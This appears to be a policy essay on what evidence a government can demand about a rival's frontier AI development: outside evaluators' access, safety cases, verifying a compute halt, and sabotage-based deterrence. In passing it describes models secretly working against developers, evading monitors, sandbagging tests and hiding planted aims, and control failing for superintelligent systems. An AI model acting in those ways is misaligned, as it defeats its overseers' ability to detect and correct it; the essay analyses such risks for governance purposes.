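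Anthropic named four things that an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also compared the arrangement with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fails because a bank cannot choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic cannot suppress an unwelcome report, but nothing in the published terms would stop it from inviting a different evaluator the following year.

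OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- *METR* will look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning.
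- *Transluce* will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- *Goodfire* will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quickly pointed out that the assessors do not have the same access as employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"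 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessing teams.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters more to the official than the missing messages, because the official wanted records showing that people follow the policy and hoped an outsider could confirm those records.

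Even narrow access can be useful if evaluators may say what they could not see. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An official should read that part of the report first. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in an earlier review, outside researchers found weaknesses in the system but could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Finding those weaknesses supports the case for outside access, and the unverified repairs are a reason to ask for a second visit.

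It also matters who chooses what the evaluators examine. Suppose a developer breaks its own rules in one training run out of ten. If the developer chooses which runs to show, it can show only those that followed the rules. If the evaluators pick five runs at random, they have a 41% chance of including at least one that broke the rules, and with twenty the chance is 88%. The official can ask who picked the runs without seeing the runs themselves.

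To rely on a METR report, an official in Beijing has to believe that an American nonprofit would publish bad news about an American company, and that nobody in Washington would pressure it. METR's right to dispute redactions helps with the first worry, but nothing in either company's arrangements helps with the worry about pressure from Washington. A report from evaluators in a third country, or from a group the two governments chose together, might be more convincing.

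Companies already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, so they would resist inspectors from a rival state. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat this partly as an engineering problem in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that American and Chinese experts helped to write. They call for secure infrastructure that would allow thorough evaluation while protecting intellectual property and preventing the theft of models. Researchers still have to build this infrastructure, so an official cannot yet ask to use it. Song, Xue and colleagues also argue that rivals can gain by sharing some safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do.

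Governments have obtained access before. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary testing by an American and a British state institute, which helped the company find and fix security problems. Britain's involvement is a precedent for access by a foreign government, but OpenAI speaks of collaboration with "allied governments". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for early US government access to frontier models. Beijing would see only the results Washington chose to share.

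### The auditor clause in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that sets out four layers of oversight for each company: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as the company intends.

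This wording is useful to the official because an auditor who did the job properly would test whether the safeguards work, not just whether they exist. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, negotiate what the auditor sees and still meet its commitments. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, so those agreements, with all their limits, are an example of what the clause can mean in practice.

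Neither a foreign government nor the US government can enforce the accord, but a rival can reasonably ask who each company's auditor is, what the audit covers and when the latest report was made. An American negotiator would find it awkward to refuse to answer, because the president signed the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for turning its measures into law later. If Congress enacted them and a public body chose the auditors, the clause would become much better evidence.

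The accord also covers only some AI companies. Its signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### A safety case open to challenge

A safety case joins policies, records, test results and outside reports into one argument, which shows the official what conclusion each piece of evidence is meant to support. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

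Apollo's upcoming work at OpenAI shows how the parts of such an argument depend on one another. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' wishes, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, the second and third provide much less reassurance, since a model might have attempted subversion without anyone noticing. GPT‑6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitors bears directly on that last claim. A safety case lets a reader see how much depends on this result, which might look like one disappointing score among many good ones in a folder of separate documents.

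A safety case means little if the developer wrote it after making the decision it was meant to inform, or left out the dangers it has no answer to. Outsiders are more likely to discover this if the developer lets them try to refute the case. Their criticism is valuable because even a small chance of a serious mistake can account for most of the risk. Suppose a developer argues that its system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 20%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1%, which is a thousand times the developer's figure. Making the developer's calculation more precise would hardly change this, but a hostile review that cut the chance of a serious mistake from 5% to 1% would reduce the overall risk to about 0.2%.

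The official should also ask who decided what "safe enough" means, because a foreign government can accept the developer's estimate of the risk and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A company collects the profit from releasing a system but bears only part of the harm if the system fails. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" that results from this. Suppose better alignment work cuts the risk from a system from 15% to 5%, and the company releases a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Even if the safety case for the release is entirely honest, a neighbouring country is now in more danger than before the improvement.

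OpenAI makes fairly modest claims about its progress. In September it called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said the complexity of AI made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its proposals covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases, each stage of development required a safety review, and a committee of its foundation's board might oversee the decisions. It also wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach during training.

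Given this admission, the official can expect OpenAI to argue that a model under training could do little harm even if it wanted to, not that it wants nothing harmful. This argument can be good for a system that its builders can contain, and a foreign expert can check parts of it, such as whether a training cluster is connected to the internet. It gets weaker as systems become better at finding ways out, so a case that was sound in November may fail for next year's model. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's list of measures but doubts that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about listing dangers one by one, since the list may be incomplete.

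In a good case, the developer also commits in advance to what result would overturn it. A company might write that it will stop training if its monitors miss more than 5% of the attacks its own testers stage. A foreign government that knows this threshold can ask for the miss rate every quarter. If no result could overturn the case, it only expresses the developer's confidence, and a careless developer can write it as easily as a careful one.

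### A checklist for every developer

OpenAI has called for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until those standards exist, officials need their own questions. They should put them to every frontier developer in the rival country, because one careless developer can cancel most of the benefit of several careful ones, and those that volunteer evidence are usually the careful ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the accompanying documents. That left it unclear whether the company had run any, and excellent evidence about another Chinese developer would not have settled the question.

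1. *Coverage.* Which companies and state bodies in the country build or run the most capable systems, including those that have signed nothing and those whose systems never leave the building?
2. *Policy.* What would make this developer stop, does the rule apply during training, and may the developer relax it if a competitor does?
3. *Records.* Can it show a decision that cost it money or time, and a breach of its own rules that it found itself?
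4. *Tests.* How many trials did it run, how closely did they resemble real use, what share of failures would the graders catch, and how often did the system seem to recognise the test?
5. *Access.* Who chose the outside evaluators and the material they examined, what did the developer refuse them, and could they publish the refusal?
6. *Safety case.* What level of risk does the developer call acceptable, who has tried to refute the argument, and what result would overturn it?
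7. *Gaps.* If a developer leaves a question unanswered, what risk would the official assign to it if it were careless? Ministers should see that figure next to the estimate for the developers that did answer.

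## Evidence to ask for if nobody can control the most capable systems

Good answers to those seven questions will do little to reassure an official who thinks that nobody can control the most capable systems. The estimate would fall substantially only with proof that the rival's developers are not building such a system or that somebody has worked out how to control one.

The earlier calculations assumed that the developers would build the system. If the probability that they do is *b*, the overall risk estimate is *b* times the risk if they build, which the official close to the unsolved-problem view put at 86.3%. With *b* at 90%, the estimate is 77.7%. Evidence that cut *b* to 20% would lower the estimate to 17.3%, whereas a good file on the developers' habits lowered this official's estimate by less than 3 points.

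Aaron Scher of MIRI has written or co-written much of the detailed work on how to verify a halt. MIRI wants a halt, so its researchers have a reason to present one as workable. Their admissions about gaps in inspection therefore deserve particular attention.

### A limit that inspectors can check

A government would ideally forbid systems above a certain level of ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer that too, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before developers have trained it. Their draft agreement instead limits the computation that goes into training, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

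- *Above 10²⁴ FLOP:* nobody may train a model.
- *Between 10²² and 10²⁴:* developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an agreed list.
- *Below 10²²:* developers need no permission.
- *Existing models:* nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits would forbid anyone to train another model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because developers keep finding more efficient methods. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, in two years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods and lets a technical body lower the limits.

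Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would break this rule by accident. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

### Finding and counting the chips

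Inspectors could begin this work with existing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic procedure. Governments declare their data centres, inspectors compare the chips inside with a register, and cameras then show whether any chips leave. The obstacle is political, because each government has to let the other's inspectors in.

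Small groups of chips are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They therefore propose that governments register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and then take up to two years to register the rest.

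New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make advanced chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Millions of chips are already in use, and smugglers have moved some of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a difference of 900,000 chips, which is enough to fill nine very large data centres.

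A small percentage error in a chip count may still leave enough chips missing to matter, so the official should ask how many are missing rather than what percentage. Suppose sales records show that a country bought two million H100s and inspectors find 1.95 million. An error of 2.5% would be respectable in most trade statistics, but the 50,000 missing chips running together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

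The missing chips need not be in one place, because developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips split between 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so its power lines and size would not reliably reveal it. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

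Better hardware could eventually do some of this remotely. A chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where the chip is. This would work only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected the work to take two to five years.

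### Checking what the chips are doing

A halt on training would still let companies run the models they already have (inference), so inspectors would need to tell training and inference apart.

One method needs little new technology and no access to a company's code. Inspectors divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips and install equipment that lets only a little data pass between pods. This hinders training across pods, which requires chips to exchange huge updates, but still allows them to answer questions in text, which requires sending out very little data. Scher and Thiergart find this approach promising, although it could obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and better distributed training might defeat it. It also can't enforce the later draft agreement's very low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on its own, because a single pod of 128 H100s could reach that in about 90 days without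 exchanging data with other pods. Inspectors would need smaller pods or additional checks.

Inspectors could also require a log of every job the chips run, then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If one logged job in 100 were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. But the operator would have to hand over code and model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, and the reruns would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

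A more ambitious proposal is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that can report or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers might take one to two years to develop a version for existing chips and another year to produce and fit it. Each government would worry that the other had built in a secret way to bypass it. In *Part III*, the last report in a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Their remedies include designing the device jointly and using two processors, one from each side, that must both authorize the chip before it will work.

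They would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a saboteur had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the saboteur had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie think a single device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run but a poor one against theft.

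### Watching people and research

Limits on computation would slowly lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on such research, and shows why enforcement would be difficult. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

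Inspectors have a better chance of detecting a secret discovery when somebody tries to use it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If inspectors read the code of every training run on declared chips, they could spot a method that nobody had published or registered. A secret team might still make discoveries, but it could not test them on the largest machines without a serious risk of detection.

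Several other measures need no new technology. Inspectors could interview the researchers who can advance the most capable systems, because there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work permanently inside AI companies, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, simply because most people obey the law, though he calls the figure speculative.

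Scher warns that a government could also use a watchlist of researchers, and a duty to question them, for political repression. An official who asks a rival to question its scientists should therefore also ask who will be present at the questioning.

### What a hidden project could escape

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI makes them harder to deal with. A covert project today needs scientists, who may talk. Once AI systems can do the research, the project may need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model, so interviews, whistleblowers and lists of experts would be much less useful. In June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A ban on training would then not be enough, because existing models could continue the research using relatively few chips.

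There is a strong argument for agreeing early on how to verify a halt. Very capable systems could help a government deceive inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can now design checks that would still work once superintelligence exists. A halt is therefore easiest to verify while systems are less capable, when most governments don't yet think they need one.

The right to inspect a suspicious site also matters. In the draft agreement, a state must open the site within 24 hours of the executive council calling for an inspection. But the council begins with two members, the United States and China, and must be unanimous, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. If intelligence services had identified 200 equally suspicious sites and one hid a cluster, 20 inspections would have a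 10% chance of finding it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse an inspection of this kind, though nobody has ever demanded one.

What the official should conclude from a year without violations depends on how good the checks are. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival has a secret project:

- If the checks would find such a project 80% of the time, a clean year lowers the probability to 4.8%.
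- If they would find it 30% of the time, a clean year lowers it only to 14.9%.

If any completed system carries an 86.3% risk of catastrophe, the official's estimate would then be about 4% or 13%. Both figures are too high if a small secret project would probably fail to build anything so capable. Even 13% is far below the official's starting estimate of 77.7%. Imperfect checks on a halt can therefore reassure this official much more than excellent evidence of careful development.

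Governments do not have to start with a full halt. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged approach that begins with a joint declaration, limited information about chips and research into verification. The two states would then open secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most important systems and data centres, and give notice of major training runs. They would next negotiate limits and test the checks before bringing the whole agreement into force. Even before the full agreement took effect, the official could compare the list of data centres and the notices of large runs with satellite pictures and sales records.

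### Promises to stop later

A developer would give up a lot by stopping today, so it is more likely to promise to stop when its systems reach a stated level of ability. For the promise to work, the developer must notice that its systems have reached that level, notice in time, and then stop. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the promise would work about a third of the time.

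Noticing depends on tests, and no test can yet establish the limit of a model's abilities. The testers may not know how to bring out an ability, and the developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the results. A foreign evaluator could at least confirm that the model it tested was the one in use. A secure part of the chip would compute a hash of the model's weights and code during the test and again during use. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take one to four years to become reliable enough for use between rival states. But matching hashes would show only that the two models are identical, and the test could still have underestimated their abilities, so the promise should take effect well below the level of ability that the official fears.

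Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait, which is that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to account for every copy of it instead of only having to prevent a large training run. A promise not to *release* systems above a certain level is weaker than a promise not to train them, since it still allows the developer to build one.

Anthropic's scaling policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

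Anthropic could drop its pledge because it had made the promise to itself. The pledge did constrain the company a little, since dropping it was bound to bring criticism, but the company evidently decided to accept that. An official should now give less weight to similar pledges from any company, especially one with a weaker reputation for caution. There were several pauses in 2026, but a company that stops for some weeks after an accident has not shown that it would stop indefinitely while its competitors carried on.

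The new condition also makes the promise depend on what other companies do. An official in Beijing would have to conclude that Anthropic would become less likely to pause as Chinese developers caught up. The promise would then be weakest in a close race, when the official would most want Anthropic to keep it. In Anthropic's defence, pausing may barely reduce the overall risk if an equally capable competitor continues. A company that says openly when it will not stop may also be more believable than one that promises to stop whatever happens.

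Anthropic's reason for the change suggests that a better promise would depend on what competitors do. A company that refuses to stop because its competitors might continue should be more willing to stop when it can see that they have stopped. Two governments could each promise to halt their own developers for as long as the other did the same, and use the checks described above to verify compliance.

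They could also make it harder to back out. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's declared clusters, and chips that would work only while several governments kept renewing their licences. Their draft agreement is milder, but it still requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large clusters. Agreeing to any of this would be a much stronger signal than a statement on a company's website, because the state would give up something it could not easily get back.

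### What would count as a solution

A halt has to last until somebody finds a way to control the systems it forbids. The official needs to decide in advance what evidence would show that somebody has, because a developer that wants to continue has a strong incentive to claim success.

The official's own engineers should be able to use the method on their own systems and get the same result. This removes the need to trust the rival's account and rules out a method that worked once for reasons nobody understands. Suppose the engineers train ten pairs of lookalike models and secretly give one model in each pair an aim that it learns to hide. The method should identify that model in all ten pairs, which someone guessing would do about once in 1,000 attempts. It should then remove the hidden aims. This would be good evidence, but planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves,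 so the test should include both.

The method also has to keep working as systems become more capable. Before training each new generation, the developer should write down what it predicts the method will achieve and what result would count as failure. Chen and colleagues' AI agents found fixes that also worked on somewhat larger models, but the step from today's models to superintelligence is much larger. A method would deserve more confidence if its results had matched the developer's predictions over many generations.

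Even a long run of successes would not show that the method works on systems people can no longer check, because all of the successes would come from systems they could. The developer therefore also needs to explain why the method works, in enough detail for people to predict when it would stop working. Engineers can trust a bridge that is longer than any built before because they understand the forces on it. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI has no comparable theory of its models.

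Scher and colleagues suggest similar conditions for ending the halt they propose, including a research field that has solved alignment problems for years and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. For two rival states, that consensus would have to include scientists from both.

Safety cases show why a weaker standard would not do. Scher and Thiergart cite four arguments that a developer might use in one:

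- *Inability:* the system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- *Control:* safeguards around the system would prevent one.
- *Trustworthiness:* the system could cause one but would not.
- *Deference:* AI advisers that people have reason to trust judge the system safe.

The argument that a system is unable to cause harm stops applying as systems improve. On the unsolved-problem view, control fails once a system is much more capable than the people and machines guarding it. Deferring to advisers requires having already shown that those advisers are trustworthy. For the most capable systems, the only remaining argument is that the system itself is trustworthy, which nobody can yet demonstrate.

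A developer might object that no technology has ever met such a standard before people used it. The objection is fair for systems whose failure people would survive, and an official can accept inability or control as an argument for those. It is much less persuasive when a failure might leave no chance to try again.

A state that had solved alignment might also refuse to share its method, because aligned systems are more useful as well as safer, and the method could help a rival compete. But if the state kept the method secret, the rival could not tell whether it had a solution or was bluffing or mistaken.

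### The comparison with nuclear locks

States have shared safety technology with their enemies before. Many American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming them. During the Cold War the United States let the Soviet Union know about these locks. It had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet weapon that a rogue officer could not fire was less dangerous to Americans too. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines how rivals share nuclear safety and security technology.

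The same reasoning should apply to AI, since a state gains if a rival's system stays under control. But the Americans had a working lock to tell the Soviets about, which engineers understood and could test. The Soviets could build their own version without trusting American hardware. A more powerful bomb also doesn't need a stronger lock, and no bomb tries to open its lock, whereas an alignment method has to keep working on a system that grows more capable and might be looking for a way around it.

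Sharing a method that nobody fully understands could do harm. If the rival's developers believed it worked, they might build a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. A state that offers such a method should therefore explain where it has failed as well as where it has succeeded.

Some AI safety measures resemble the locks, in that engineers understand them well enough to teach them and each state could build its own. States could exchange techniques for protecting model weights from theft, isolating a system during tests and keeping records that nobody can alter. On the view that alignment is unsolved, these measures would not control a superintelligence, but they could prevent lesser accidents and make a halt easier to verify.

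### Whether admitting ignorance reassures

If nobody can control the most capable systems, a developer that is confident it can control them is wrong and likely to act on its mistake. It should therefore reassure rival states less than a developer that admits it has no solution.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 2% chance that a rival's developer has found a real solution. Suppose also that a developer with a solution would announce it 90% of the time, and a developer without one would wrongly claim to have it 10% of the time. After an announcement, the chance that the solution is real rises only to about 16%. In the other 84% of cases, the developer believes that it can safely build something it cannot control. The official should therefore be more worried after the announcement, unless it came with a method that others could test.

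A developer that admits it has not solved alignment has at least judged its position correctly. The admission also makes its other statements a little more believable, since it could have claimed success instead. And it gives two governments a reason to discuss a halt, which is hard to do if one of them claims it has nothing to fear.

However, admitting that a system cannot be controlled does not make it any safer. A developer that admits this and keeps building may be more alarming than one that sincerely thinks it can control the system, because it has knowingly accepted the risk on everyone else's behalf.

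Admissions have also become common, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic have made them while their companies continued to train larger models. If 80% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones would make one, hearing it should raise the official's confidence that a developer is careful only from 50% to 57%. An official in Beijing could also take an American admission as an attempt to slow China down. Pachocki's warning, for example, came with a request for rules that would bind OpenAI's competitors.

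The arguments against relying on an admission are weaker when the developer also halts. The admission is then much stronger evidence, because it explains why halting is in the developer's own interest. A state that thinks it could control superintelligence has an obvious motive to cheat on a ban, since it might gain an enormous advantage, but a state that thinks it would lose control has much less to gain. If that state's leaders publicly say they would lose control, pay for checks on themselves and refuse to fund the forbidden research, the official has some reason to think that they mean it. By contrast, a government that boasts that it can control superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to doubt that it would keep to a ban.

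For an official deciding what evidence to offer, a useful statement would include the level of ability beyond which the developers cannot show that they have control, their commitment to stay below it, and a way for a foreign government to check that they do.

### Evidence that is useful on either view

Most officials will not be certain that control is impossible, so they can prioritize evidence that would also be useful if careful practice makes a large difference.

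| Evidence | Can a rival provide it now? | Use if careful practice makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Register and count of chips | Yes, for large data centres | High: shows which developers need assessing |
| Checks on what chips are doing | In part; the best methods need new technology | High: reveals training runs missing from the records |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Yes | High: staff know whether a company follows its policy |
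| Inspectors inside companies | Yes | High: they can watch decisions and ask for records |
| Limits on training and research | In part; small hidden projects could escape | Moderate: allow time for safety work, but may forbid systems that careful developers could control |
| Promise to stop at a stated ability | Yes, but outsiders can seldom enforce it | Moderate: gives outsiders something to hold the developer to |
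| Alignment method that others can reproduce | No | High: even a partial method lowers the risk |
| Admission that no solution exists | Yes | Low: many careless developers would say the same |

An official undecided between the two views should begin by asking for the chip register and protected whistleblowing. Neither requires new technology, and the rival can provide both without first agreeing that its developers should stop.

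## How a rival may act on the evidence

A state that shares evidence of its safety practice hopes its rival will relax. After revising its estimate of that state, the rival might instead speed up its own AI programme, copy safety methods that don't work or try to sabotage the other state's project. Proof that the other state's engineers are competent can encourage all three responses, because its leaders can use a system that stays under control.

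### When a rival's success is as frightening as its failure

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's project to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps it. As Wildeford summarizes the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a rival that kept control could build still better AI, improve its cyberattacks and speed up its military research.

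Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond with sabotage, ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They want to turn this threat into a system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would try to reach superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, this system threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that governments tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, above all fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight. If a rival continued, the other governments would start with mild disruption and escalate. Over time, they would add inspections.

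The receiving state's motive for sabotage depends on the harm it expects from letting the rival's project finish. Let q be the probability that the rival loses control of the finished system, L the harm the receiving state expects if that happens, and D the harm it expects if the rival keeps control and uses the system to dominate others. The expected harm is then q × L + (1 − q) × D. Proof of good practice lowers q, which gives L less weight and D more. In the invented examples below, 100 stands for the destruction of the receiving state, and the proof lowers q from 40% to 20%.

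| What the receiving state fears | L | D | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly accidents | 100 | 10 | 46 | 28 |
| Accidents and domination equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mainly domination | 30 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The middle row is closest to the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and in that row the file changes nothing. In the first row, a state that rated the downside of sabotage (including the risk of war) at 40 would have had a reason to attack before it read the file, but not afterwards. In the last row, a state that rated the downside at 65 would have tolerated the project before it read the file, but would have a reason to attack afterwards. The last row could apply because losing control is not always catastrophic, and a state may expect most of the damage to fall on its rival.

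On the unsolved-problem view, q stays close to 100% for the most capable systems whatever the file contains. The motive for sabotage then comes almost entirely from L, and the file can weaken that motive only with evidence that the rival isn't building such a system.

Security is part of good safety practice, but proof that nobody can steal a model could make a rival more likely to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state may resort to force if it cannot keep pace by stealing its rival's research. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But weak security lets criminals and other states take the model too, so a developer can hardly offer it as reassurance.

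### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, and so may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because it can steer developers away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend money on defences. Their reply is reasonable, but slowing a rival down is a much more modest aim than deterring it.

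Another objection is that states could not carry out the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise easier targets, such as AI companies with lax security and the fragile supply chain for advanced chips. Attacks on these would probably delay a project, though a delay of some months might only make the rival more secretive.

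States might also attack too soon. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which sabotage becomes justified, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side scrutinises the other with near-paranoia. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* similarly argues that the uncertainty invites miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a power cut is much easier to notice than a change in how a company does its research.

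Hendrycks and Khoja report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They say most projections range from months to years. In either case, a rival deciding whether to attack needs to know what the developers are doing now. Advance notice of large training runs, and of any move towards fully automated research, could prevent more mistakes than a long account of the developers' procedures.

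Mazarr also disputes the premise that whoever controls superintelligence will dominate everyone else. He expects it to arrive in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so no single moment gives one state complete superiority. If he is right, D is smaller than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies, and proof of competence should reassure rivals more. But he adds that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a government that expects sudden domination may attack even if it is wrong.

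### Two governments deciding whether to race

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that people use to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack the project. AI would have to improve very fast to give anyone such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a winner that kept control might lose its democracy, because a few people would command a system that nobody else in the country could resist.

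They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that neither races but will race if it expects the other to. The table ranks the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

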